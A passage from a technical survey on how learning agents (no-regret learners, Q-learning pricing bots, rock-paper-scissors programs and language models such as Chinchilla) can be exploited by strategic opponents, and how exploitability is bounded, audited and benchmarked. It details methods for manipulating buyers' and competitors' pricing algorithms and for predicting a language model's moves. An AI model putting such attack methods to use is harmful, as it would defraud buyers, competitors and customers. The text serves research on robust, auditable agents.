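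3. If some substitute would have gained the learner ρ per round, the exploiter may have earned more than V, but by no more than Cρ, where C is a constant that depends on the game.
4. Averaging over the learner's actions gives the result:

$$\text{exploiter's average payoff} \;\le\; V + C \cdot \frac{\mathrm{SwapRegret}_T}{T}.$$

In the three-action game, C is 2. While the learner played Left, the exploiter played Top and Bottom in a ratio of 500 to 25 and earned 0. Left was still a best response to that mix. While the learner played Right, the exploiter played only Bottom, so the learner could have gained 1 per round by switching to Mid. The learner's average swap regret was 0.475, so the bound is 2 × 0.475 = 0.95, which equals what the exploiter earned per round on average.

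A no-swap-regret learner would not have stayed on Right for 475 rounds. It keeps a separate record of payoffs for the rounds when it plays each action. When it moves to Right, the record for Right is almost empty, so the 500 rounds of Top no longer count against Mid. After a few rounds of Bottom, Mid looks better than Right, and the exploiter starts losing 2 per round.

Such learners are fairly easy to build. Hartline describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action, with each copy producing a mix of actions. The learner finds a mix whose probabilities stay the same if it draws an action from the mix and then uses that action's copy to choose the final action. It then gives each copy the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability that the copy was used.

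Low swap regret is also necessary. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in games where both players simply choose an action each round, the algorithms that an exploiter cannot manipulate are exactly those with low swap regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that all no-swap-regret algorithms offer an opponent the same set of long-run outcomes, though they may differ in how quickly they reach them.

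### How long the guarantee takes to matter

The bound says little until swap regret per round is small compared with 1/C. For a learner with k actions and a payoff range of h, Hartline gives a swap-regret bound of

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{T}}$$

per round. In the three-action game the range is 2, so the bound is about 0.23 after 1,000 rounds. Multiplying by C shows only that the exploiter earns no more than 0.46 per round. It would take about 2.1 million rounds to bring that limit down to 0.01. These are worst-case figures and a learner may do much better, but a learner with a lifetime of a few thousand rounds gets little reassurance from the theorem.

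C can also be very large. Hartline gives this example, in which e is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, e |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the exploiter might play Up. But the learner loses only e by playing Left against Up, while the exploiter gains 1. If the exploiter always plays Up and the learner's average swap regret is r, the exploiter earns r/e per round. With e = 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 means the learner plays Left half the time and the exploiter earns 0.5 per round.

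The exploiter here can profit without misleading anyone, because the learner is slow to correct a mistake that hardly affects its own payoff. A tester who measures a swap regret of 0.005 therefore cannot call the learner safe without knowing how much an opponent can gain from the learner's small mistakes.

### Zero-sum games and noisy learners

In zero-sum games, an exploiter's gain per round against a no-regret learner must shrink towards zero, but its total gain can keep growing. Suppose the learner is the matcher in matching pennies and uses Hedge with a step size of 0.01. In the first round, the learner is equally likely to show either side, so the exploiter shows heads and breaks even on average. The learner then shows heads with probability 0.505, and the exploiter gains 0.01 on average by showing tails. The learner's totals for heads and tails are now equal again, so the exploiter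 can repeat the two moves. Over 10,000 rounds, the exploiter gains 50, or 0.005 per round. Over a million rounds, with the step size cut to 0.001 to suit the longer run, it gains 500, or 0.0005 per round.

Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, find that such cycles are the best play in a wide class of two-action zero-sum games, those where the payoffs are rational numbers and neither player has an action that is always better. The best sequence repeats with a fixed period, except for a short stretch at the end. If one of the exploiter's actions shifts the gap between the learner's totals by 1 and the other shifts it by 2 in the opposite direction, the cycle lasts three rounds.

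This kind of exploitation depends on predicting small changes in the learner's behaviour, so random errors in the learner's records might be expected to prevent it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, show that usually they do not. They study a family of algorithms that includes Hedge, add noise to the learner's payoff totals, and let its step size shrink in proportion to t<sup>−ρ</sup>, where t is the round and ρ is between 0 and 1. The exploiter knows the update rule but never sees the noise. What it can win above the game value depends on how it plays:

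- If the exploiter repeats one fixed strategy, it profits only while the learner is still making mistakes against that strategy. For Hedge, the total stays below a constant however long the game lasts.
- Several of the learner's actions may be equally good against the exploiter's equilibrium strategy, and the learner may settle on a mix of them that some other strategy beats. By shifting towards that strategy slowly enough not to disturb the learner, the exploiter can win a total that grows like T<sup>ρ</sup>.
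- By alternating its moves as in the matching pennies example, the exploiter can win a total that grows like T<sup>1−ρ</sup>, provided the learner keeps reacting.

At the usual ρ = ½, both active methods give growth of √T, the same as without noise. But noise can help the learner if errors accumulate from round to round and ρ is below ½. The errors can then grow until they largely determine what the learner plays, so that it hardly reacts to the exploiter. When this happens in matching pennies, no sequence fixed in advance can win more than the order of √T. For 10,000 rounds and ρ = ¼, that is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

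### Private information and several moves

The swap-regret guarantee covers games in which each player picks one action per round. In Bayesian games, such as auctions, players have private information, and in sequential games, such as poker and bargaining, they make several moves. In both, a player chooses a plan with an action for every situation, so it is less clear what a swap should mean.

Suppose a card player bets half the time when its cards are strong and half the time when they are weak. It might toss a coin each round to choose between betting with any hand and not betting at all, or between betting only with strong cards and betting only with weak ones. An observer would see the same betting rates, but replacing one plan with another can have different effects in the two cases, so the swap regret can differ too.

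*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* dealt with this by describing the learner's play in whichever way gives the lowest regret. If the resulting measure, *polytope swap regret*, is low, the exploiter is limited to the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) then proved a partial converse. If a learner that sees only its own rewards has high polytope swap regret in one Bayesian game, an opponent can exploit it in some Bayesian game. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that the exploiter may have many more actions in the second game than in the first.

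Arunachaleswaran and colleagues define *profile swap regret* for learners that also see their opponent's actions, and calculate it from the average record of both sides' play. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in both Bayesian and sequential games. They also give efficient algorithms that keep it low. Against these algorithms, an exploiter's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows no faster than √(dT), where d measures the size of the game.

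But calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, so probably no method is efficient in every case. An outsider who has only the logs may therefore be unable to check whether a learner guarantees low profile swap regret, even though a developer can build one that does.

### Several learners at once

All of these guarantees are for one learner facing one exploiter. With two learners, even the lower bound on the exploiter's payoff can fail. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which the learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, and the exploiter earns 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. If the learners start on the outcome that gives the exploiter 0, they can stay there forever without regret, even though the exploiter's Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the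 equilibrium it prefers. In a second example, the exploiter averages −⅓, although its Stackelberg value is 0 when the learners choose the equilibrium that is worst for it.

The upper limit can also fail, according to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026). In its example, two learners and an exploiter each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 by matching the exploiter, and the exploiter earns 1 when the learners choose different numbers. Both learners run the same no-swap-regret algorithm, built with the Blum–Mansour construction, but draw their actions independently.

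The learners disagree most often, half the time, when each is equally likely to choose 0 or 1. The exploiter can keep them close to even odds by alternating between 0 and 1. Tossing a fair coin every round works less well, because chance runs of 0s or 1s pull both learners in the same direction and make them agree more often. No other fixed strategy matches the alternating sequence either, so the exploiter gains by varying its play over time even though neither learner has significant swap regret.

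The gain in this example is small. The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round over the best fixed strategy, and a rough calculation gives a true figure of about 0.016. Collina and colleagues also compare the exploiter with what a fixed strategy would earn against the same learners, not with the Stackelberg value used above. Still, the example shows that a guarantee for one copy of an agent does not automatically extend to two copies facing the same opponent.

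If the learners could share random draws that the exploiter never saw, they could act as a single player and the two-player guarantee would apply. Copies run by one developer might do this, but competing sellers on a marketplace usually could not. For learners that must randomise separately, Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that keep each learner's swap regret low and jointly prevent manipulation. In an extended version, a learner that detects others departing from the agreed procedure switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm. Its own swap regret stays low, but the joint protection is lost.

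These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can be very slow in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. If efficient algorithms could give the same protection in every game, they would also provide an efficient randomised method for approximating Nash equilibria in any two-player game, and complexity theorists generally doubt that such a method exists.

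## Learning algorithms that bid and set prices

Online markets already depend on learning algorithms. Advertisers use software that adjusts their bids for space next to search results, and sellers on sites such as Amazon, eBay and Airbnb use algorithms to set prices. Hartline notes that many marketplaces supply these algorithms to their participants. Such a marketplace knows exactly how its customers' agents learn, and it may also run the auctions they bid in.

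### A seller that trains its buyer to overpay

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that offers one item per round to a buyer whose bids come from a no-regret algorithm. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly from round to round, and the algorithm keeps a separate record for each value. Each round, the seller sets what each possible bid wins and costs, but it can't charge more than the bid.

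In their example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 0.25 per round on average, the Stackelberg value, and can do so with a price of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Over 1,200 rounds that comes to 300, while the items are worth 600 to the buyer in total.

Suppose the buyer can bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which always wins. The seller charges nothing for a winning bid in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600. A mean-based buyer, which almost always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, keeps bidding 1 until the total payoff from that bid falls to zero.

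| Item's value | Free items | Surplus after 600 rounds | Items bought for 1 | Loss on each | Final surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 | 75 | 100 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 150 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The seller collects 400, a third more than it could with a fixed price, so the learning rule's exploitability is about 0.08 per round. The free items give the high bid such a good record that the buyer keeps overpaying for items worth 0.25 until round 800 and for items worth 0.5 until the end. The buyer still has no regret, because at each value it does at least as well as it would by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1.

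The buyer kept a surplus of 150, compared with 300 if the seller had charged 0.25 throughout. The seller gained 100 of the difference. Neither side got the other 50, because the buyer stopped buying low-value items after around round 800.

With a wider range of bids, the seller can take almost all of the surplus. Braverman and colleagues construct an auction in which the buyer wins every item, but each bid is a bargain at first and overpriced later, timed so that the buyer's early gains are almost entirely lost. The seller can fix all the terms in advance, without knowing how often each value occurs or which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

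Never bidding more than the item is worth partly protects a buyer. The seller can still refuse bids below 0.5 for the first 400 rounds and accept 0.25 after that. When the item is worth 1, the buyer learns to bid 0.5 in the early rounds, and the total payoff from bidding 0.25 stays below the total from bidding 0.5 through the last round.

Full protection requires a different learning rule. In the free-then-expensive auction, the buyer ended with no surplus from the items worth 0.5. If it had treated them like the items worth 0.25, it would have stopped buying at round 800 and kept a surplus of 50. Braverman and colleagues' modified algorithm makes this comparison. At each value, it has low regret relative to every fixed bid and to the way it bids at every lower value. The buyer then has almost nothing to gain by acting as if its value were lower. Truthful auctions have to meet the same condition,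 and a seller who runs one with a single buyer can't earn more than by setting the best fixed price.

| Seller's strategy | Buyer's learning rule | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | Any no-regret algorithm | About 300 |
| Minimum bid falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | Mean-based, never bids above value | 350 |
| Free, then a price of 1 | Mean-based | 400 |
| Full-surplus auction | Mean-based | Close to 600 |
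| Any strategy | Modified algorithm | At most about 300 |

These figures ignore learning errors, which matter less over longer runs. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's advertising auctions by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, which found that most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the model plausible, but it doesn't show that real bidders are vulnerable, because the modified algorithm also has no regret.

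### Attacks on pricing algorithms

Competing sellers can exploit each other's algorithms too. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, attacked three pricing algorithms from earlier work by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and colleagues. All three use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price the seller could charge next, given current market prices. The researchers trained each algorithm against a copy of itself, then stopped its learning and put it in a simulated market with an attacker.

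The attacker had no advance information about its competitor's algorithm, but it had access to both sellers' prices and its own profits. It varied its price and recorded how the competitor responded until it had covered every combination of prices it could reach, which took at most 1,753 steps. Rocher and colleagues point out that some Amazon sellers' algorithms change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day, so at 500 changes a day the exploration would take about three and a half days at most. The attacker could then use the recorded responses to calculate the most profitable repeating sequence of prices, much as a computer calculates a best response to a frozen poker program.

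In the table below, the algorithm's profit per step comes first and the other seller's second.

| Algorithm | Against a copy | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

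In the first market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller. The attacker charges 0.60 while the frozen algorithm stays at 0.80 and sells nothing. The attack also worked in markets with two competitors, where the attacker earned between 0.238 and 0.280.

An owner whose profits vanish would probably intervene, so the researchers retrained the algorithm after each attack and then let the attacker start again. Klein's and Calvano's algorithms recovered some of their profits each time, but the next attack still succeeded. Against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm, the attacker did well for three episodes, and then both sides earned nothing. Retraining therefore made the attack less profitable over time but did not remove the weakness. If an owner would retrain in practice, a lifetime measure should include the retraining, and the figures for a single attack may overstate an exploiter's long-run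 earnings.

The attacker can try to avoid provoking a response from the competitor's owner. When Rocher and colleagues required it to keep the competitor's profit within 0.04 of the original level, it still earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 against the three algorithms. They think maximising joint profit would be more stable, because it gives the owner less reason to intervene. But against Klein's and Calvano's algorithms, maximising joint profit earned no more in total than two copies of the same algorithm earned without an attacker.

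Most of these results measure the exploitability of frozen policies that a learning rule produced. The researchers suggest that an attacker who arrived during training could teach the algorithm to set high prices, but they didn't test this. (A later section covers opponents built to steer Q-learners while they are still learning.)

All of this evidence comes from simulations with artificial customers who respond only to price. Studies of real sellers and human participants have mostly examined whether algorithms raise prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which prices rose substantially after both firms in a local duopoly adopted algorithmic pricing. Werner (2025) compared simulated markets of self-learning algorithms with laboratory markets that included human sellers, and found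 that algorithms could make markets more collusive. Neither result shows one seller exploiting another's learning rule.

A firm with some idea of its opponents' incentives could take those incentives into account when choosing its learning rule. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a learner that assigns a probability to each set of payoffs its opponent might have. The opponent knows the learning rule and best responds to it over the whole interaction. The paper proves that the no-regret algorithm that earns the learner the most on average can be computed efficiently. Roughly, this algorithm offers each type of opponent a particular pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from that pattern.

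### Owners who misinform their own agents

A learning agent's owner can also manipulate it. In many markets, the owner enters a few private details, such as production costs or the value of a click, and the agent acts on them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the owner can often gain by entering false ones.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm's production cost is 0.5 per unit. Both firms use regret-minimising agents, whose average play in this kind of market converges to the equilibrium for whatever costs the firms report to them.

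| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (both true) | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than the true cost justifies. The other agent responds to the lower price by cutting production, and firm 1's profit rises by an eighth. If both owners report the cost that is best for them given the other's report, they end up at 0.4 each and both earn less than if they had both reported honestly.

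Firm 1's profit in the second row equals its Stackelberg value, because the false report has the same effect as announcing a quantity of 0.25 and sticking to it. Exploitability is usually measured relative to the Stackelberg value, so it is zero here, even though firm 2 lost 44% of its profit. No-swap-regret agents would not have prevented this loss, since they only stop an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value.

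Kolumbus and Nisan prove that owners often have an incentive to misreport their payoffs to their own learning agents. This happens, for example, whenever one player has an action that is always best, the Stackelberg outcome differs from the equilibrium, and the owner can misreport enough of the payoffs. The standard advice for human bidders is to bid below their value in first-price auctions and to bid their true value in second-price auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan find the reverse for owners of learning agents, who do best to report their values honestly to their agents in first-price auctions and gain by misreporting them in second-price auctions.

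### Auditing regret from market data

Someone who can't inspect a pricing algorithm may still be able to estimate its regret from its sales records. Hartline and colleagues propose doing this to detect collusion. They reason that a seller is competing if it responds about as well as possible to market conditions, so they look for low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret.

The seller has to record the probability it gave to each price in every round, the price it actually posted and the quantity it sold. The auditor also needs a range of plausible values for the seller's cost per unit. The audit then works as follows:

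1. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at each price in each round. For the posted price, the estimate is the quantity sold divided by the probability of posting that price. For all other prices, it is zero. If a seller posts a price one time in ten and sells one unit, the estimate is ten units. These estimates are very noisy but correct on average.
2. For one possible cost, the auditor uses these estimates to calculate the seller's swap regret.
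3. The auditor repeats this for every cost in the range and keeps the lowest regret, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller rarely tried some of the prices.
5. The seller passes if the result is no more than twice the target regret.

An algorithm that doesn't explore enough can explore more by posting random prices in a small share of rounds, but the audit may still need a very large amount of data. Suppose there are five possible prices, the target regret is 5% of the highest price and the auditor wants 95% confidence. If a tenth of the seller's prices are random, so that it posts each price at least 2% of the time, the margin of error from the published formula stays above the pass mark for about 90 million rounds. If only a hundredth are random, it does so for almost 9 billion. The formula covers the worst case,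 and Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as future work.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed the requirement that sellers try every price. For prices a seller never posts, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest. They also give a new reason to use swap regret. In a market they construct, one seller manipulates a mean-based competitor into charging more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers profit and have low ordinary regret, so they would pass an audit of ordinary regret. Customers pay the higher prices, a harm that an exploitability score based only on the two sellers' payoffs would not measure.

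A pass means that the seller's swap regret during the audited period was probably low for at least one cost in the range, though that may not be the seller's true cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated Q-learning sellers that charged more than the competitive price. The estimated regret was high when the cost range was narrow and accurate, but low when the range extended far above the true cost.

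The audit can also bound how much an opponent exploited the learner. By the inequality in the previous section, an opponent's average gain above the Stackelberg value is at most C times the learner's swap regret. If C is 2 and the audit shows that swap regret was at most 0.1, the opponent gained at most 0.2 per round above the Stackelberg value. This is an upper bound on what the actual opponent won, while a trained exploiter gives a lower bound on what an opponent could win.

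Using that bound requires knowing the seller's true cost and C, which depends on the opponent's payoffs. The bound can also fail if the learner has private information. The buyer that overpaid in the example above had zero swap regret as well as zero regret, because it would not have gained at any value by replacing either bid with the other. It would have passed an audit of its bids while the seller was earning a third more than the Stackelberg value.

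The audit can also raise false alarms about exploitability. A seller might keep its price high because it expects a competitor to retaliate against a cut. The calculation holds the competitor's prices fixed, so it would show regret even if nobody was exploiting the seller. Hartline and colleagues intend the audit to flag such behaviour, which they regard as collusive, but this makes a failed audit weak evidence of exploitability.

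The most serious limitation is that sales records include only the opponents the algorithm happened to meet. In the three-action game from the previous section, a follow-the-leader learner whose opponent always plays Top will always play Left, and even a perfectly accurate audit would find no swap regret. Yet an opponent that switched to Bottom halfway through earned 0.95 per round against the same learning rule. Hartline, Wang and Zhang stress that their audit estimates the regret of one run, not of the algorithm itself. They consider this appropriate for a regulator judging a seller's past conduct, but a firm deciding whether to deploy the algorithm also needs to know how it would respond to opponents missing from the records.

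## Repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs

In population-based evaluation, a tester assembles a varied set of opponents that the learner has not yet met, then plays the learner against each of them. Lanctot and colleagues built such a test for repeated rock-paper-scissors, using 43 programs from two competitions that the games researcher Darse Billings organised in 1999 and 2000. Competitors wrote 25 of the programs, and the other 18 were "seed" programs added to the field, many of them deliberately weak.

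A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round pays 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A program can use the full history of the current match, but it isn't told who its opponent is and keeps no data from earlier matches, so the learner's lifetime is a single match.

### Why this game isolates the learning rule

In rock-paper-scissors, unlike in Go, no move is better than another, and a player who moves at random breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent's next move from the history of the match. If the opponent is also adapting, this means working out its learning rule. But a player that acts on its predictions becomes predictable to any opponent that can work out how it makes them.

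In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), an online discussion before the first contest, Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which breaks even whatever the opponent does, from "maximal" play, which takes risks to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. He warned competitors that a random player would finish in the middle of the field because it couldn't take advantage of the weaker programs.

Suppose an opponent has played rock 30 times, paper 45 times and scissors 25 times. If it keeps to these proportions, always playing scissors earns an average of 0.15 per round. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes a more cautious strategy called Henny, which picks one of the opponent's past moves at random and plays whatever beats it. Henny earns about 0.03 per round against the same proportions. But if the opponent notices and switches to rock, always playing scissors loses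 every round, while Henny at first loses an average of only 0.15 per round.

### Reasoning about being predicted

Iocaine Powder, written by Dan Egnor, won the 1999 competition. Bozsolik, in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, explains how it chooses a move:

1. It makes several predictions. One method expects the opponent's most frequent move. Another looks for earlier stretches of the match that resemble the last few rounds and expects whatever usually came next.
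2. It turns each method into six candidate moves, based on different assumptions about how far ahead the opponent is thinking. Three assume that the method correctly describes the opponent. The other three assume that the opponent is using the same method to predict Iocaine Powder.
3. It checks how well each candidate would have done so far and plays the most successful one. It also compares records over different periods, such as the last 10 or 100 rounds, in case the opponent has changed its behaviour.

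Suppose a method predicts rock for the opponent and, with the players' positions swapped, also predicts rock for Iocaine Powder. The six candidates are then:

| Assumption about the opponent | Opponent plays | Iocaine Powder plays |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the predicted pattern | Rock | Paper |
| It expects that paper | Scissors | Rock |
| It expects that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| It predicts rock from Iocaine Powder | Paper | Scissors |
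| It expects that scissors | Rock | Paper |
| It expects that paper | Scissors | Rock |

Both groups stop at three steps because a fourth would lead back to the first. Iocaine Powder also includes random guessing among its methods. Random guessing has a record close to zero, so the program switches to it when a stronger opponent has beaten all the other candidates.

Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, added more predictors to Iocaine Powder's design and won the 2000 competition. Both programs limit their losses by detecting when their predictions fail, but that doesn't make them unexploitable. Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its play, and Bozsolik expects that a program written specifically to beat it would succeed.

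### Average return and worst loss

Lanctot and colleagues score a player π in two ways. *Population return* is its average result against the 43 programs, and *within-population exploitability* is the most that any one of them wins from it:

$$\mathrm{Return}(\pi)=\frac{1}{43}\sum_{b} u(\pi,b), \qquad \mathrm{Expl}_{\mathrm{pop}}(\pi)=\max_{b}\, u(b,\pi).$$

Here $u(\pi,b)$ is the average total that π earns in a match against program b, and $u(b,\pi)$ is what b earns.

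| Player | Average return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| PopRL, the best trained agent | 258.0 | 11.0 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| PhasenBott | 232.2 | 111.7 |
| Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 |
| Uniform random player | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000 |

PopRL is a neural network that trained against all 43 programs and a second copy of itself. Chinchilla had no training for the game. In each round, it read the history and predicted the opponent's next move, and the researchers' code played the move that beat the predicted one.

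Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither score is enough by itself. RussRocker4 has a good average, and it came fourth in the 1999 competition according to the International Computer Games Association's *Roshambo* page. But another program beats it by 530 points a match. Judging only by the largest loss would rank a random player above almost every other player, even though it never exploits its opponents.

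The two scores often pull in different directions. Lanctot and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps swap regret low, and varied the information it could use:

| What the algorithm takes into account | Average return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall record of each move | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| The last round (9 possible histories) | 168.0 | 48.4 |
| The last two rounds (81 possible histories) | 173.5 | 99.9 |
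| Six simple rules based on the last round | 156.9 | 15.7 |

In the second and third rows, the algorithm learns separately for each possible history. This lets it detect more patterns, but with 81 histories, each one occurs only about 12 times in a match. A low-regret guarantee offers little protection over so few rounds.

The six rules in the last row suggest either player's previous move, the move that beats it or the move that loses to it. The algorithm learns which suggestions to follow. It has a smaller loss than the version with no history and earns more than twice as much, so a better design can improve both scores. In all four settings, the algorithm's largest loss is also smaller than that of each of three alternatives designed to limit other kinds of regret.

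### Why a random player appears to lose

The random player's largest loss should be zero, because no strategy can beat it on average. The reported value is 9.3, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest may come from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. They also mention the predictability of computer-generated random numbers.

Noise can account for most of the reported 9.3. Against a random player, the total for a 1,000-round match has a standard deviation of about 26. Averaging 50 matches against each opponent reduces that to about 3.7, and the highest of 43 such averages will typically be about 8. The 9.3 was based on the 50 most recent evaluations, so it is close to what chance would produce. One of the 43 programs is also a random player, and its largest loss was only 1.2 because the researchers played 1,000 matches for each pair of programs.

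Small differences in this score can therefore mean very little. A Q-learning agent that remembered ten rounds had a largest loss of 8.6 and an average return of −0.5, much like a random player. It had about 3.5 billion possible histories to learn about but trained for at most a billion rounds, so it probably learned very little. Chinchilla played only ten matches against each opponent, and even a random player would typically show a largest loss of about 18 with so few matches.

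A tester can avoid this bias by using one set of matches to find the opponent that wins the most against the agent and a separate set to measure how much that opponent wins. More matches reduce the noise but never eliminate it.

A random player can be exploited if an opponent can predict its random-number generator. Before the 1999 competition, Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that reverse-engineered the generator and won every round against the random player. Billings named it the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the main event.

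### How much the population misses

Testing against a limited set of opponents makes a program's largest loss look too small, and this error can be far larger than the overestimate caused by noise. Lanctot and colleagues measured this underestimate by separately training eight opponents, which remembered between one and ten rounds, against each of the 43 programs. Four opponents used Q-learning and four used IMPALA, a reinforcement learning method for neural networks. The researchers took the best result among the eight as the program's exploitability.

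These trained opponents won 420 points per match on average, while each program's most damaging opponent within the population won an average of 316, about 75% as much. For most programs, the proportion was between 50% and 100%. Lanctot and colleagues considered this consistent enough to use the population score for the rest of their work, since it takes much less computing.

The gap is wider than this average suggests for programs that are hard to beat. Six of the 43 programs lose more than 900 points to another member of the population, so a trained opponent can win almost nothing more from them. Based on the published figures, the best opponents in the population won at most 64% as many points from the other 37 as trained opponents did.

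Trained opponents can miss weaknesses too. PiBot takes its moves from the digits of pi, so an opponent programmed to use the same digits can win all 1,000 rounds, but no program in the population beats it by more than 81 points. Chinchilla has a similar weakness. The researchers' code always played the move that beat the one the model predicted as most likely. An exploiter with its own copy of the model could in principle calculate every move in advance and win 1,000 points, compared with the 46 found using the population.

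*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) used an opponent of roughly this kind. It had access to a language model's probability of choosing each move and played the move most likely to win the current round. Aligned models, which had received further training after learning to predict text, did worse than base models, which the paper attributes to their more predictable choices. This opponent was not the strongest possible, because it never sacrificed a round to influence later ones.

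### How much weight the worst case should get

Lanctot and colleagues rank players by a single number, the average return minus the largest loss. They justify this by noting that both scores use the same units, but that is no reason to give them equal weight. They allow for different weights in other settings.

Half of this combined score is what a player would earn on average if it met its worst opponent in half of its matches and a randomly chosen program in the rest. The weight on the worst opponent therefore depends on how often the tester expects to meet an exploiter. PhasenBott has a combined score of 120.5. Shofar, another competition entry, has 135.1, with an average return of 152.0 and a largest loss of 16.9. PhasenBott would still earn more than Shofar if the worst opponent turned up in less than 46% of matches.

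In most markets, it would be extreme to assume that nearly half of an agent's opponents are the worst possible one. But exploiters may not be rare either, because they have a reason to seek out agents they can beat. Reporting both scores lets an agent's owner choose how much weight to give each. Greenberg does well under any weighting because it has the highest average return and loses almost nothing to any opponent.

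### Choosing the opponents and holding some back

In a 1999 discussion before the first competition, Randolph Jones argued that the contest would reward whoever was lucky enough to pick a strategy that suited the other entries. Billings replied that strong programs would win whatever the exact mix of entries. That seems right for Greenberg, which loses to hardly any other program. Chinchilla's average depends much more on its opponents, because two-thirds of its return comes from the six lowest-ranked programs. It averages 201 points against all 43 programs, but 79 without those six.

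A poor choice of opponents can distort both scores. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011) gives the example of a field in which nine players move at random and one always plays rock. Always playing paper wins 55% of matches in this field, compared with 50% for random play. No opponent in the field beats the always-paper strategy on average, so its within-population exploitability is zero, apart from noise, even though a player who always chose scissors would beat it in every round.

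A useful population therefore needs weak programs that reward a player for exploiting them, strong programs that punish predictable play, and at least one program able to exploit each mistake the learner is likely to make. Some of these specialists may be terrible players in general. AntiFlatBot was built to beat one program that tries to play each move equally often, and it loses almost every round to its own worst opponent. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their score depends on having such specialists, and that every new domain needs its own set. (A tester can also add opponents by training exploiters, which a later section covers.)

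An agent can also do well by learning how the particular programs in the test play. When Lanctot and colleagues trained an IMPALA agent against all 43 programs, it averaged about 220 points per match. They then trained it against 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. It averaged only 120 to 130 points against the unfamiliar programs. Training the agent to also identify its opponent added 11 to 16 points.

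PopRL trained on the same 43 programs it faced in the test, so its score of 258 measures how well it plays against familiar opponents and is not directly comparable with Chinchilla's 201. A credible test would keep some programs out of training, preferably all the programs that share certain styles of play, because near-copies of familiar programs would make the test too easy. Keeping the test programs secret would also help, because competitors can tune their agents against any program whose code is public.

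Most of the 43 programs try to predict an opponent's next move. Lanctot and colleagues don't describe any that first teach an opponent what to expect. In the 1999 discussion, Mark Zwicker suggested such a strategy, which would feed a predictive program an obvious pattern for 50 rounds, losing every time, and then exploit what the program had learned for the next hundred or more.

### Results with newer language models

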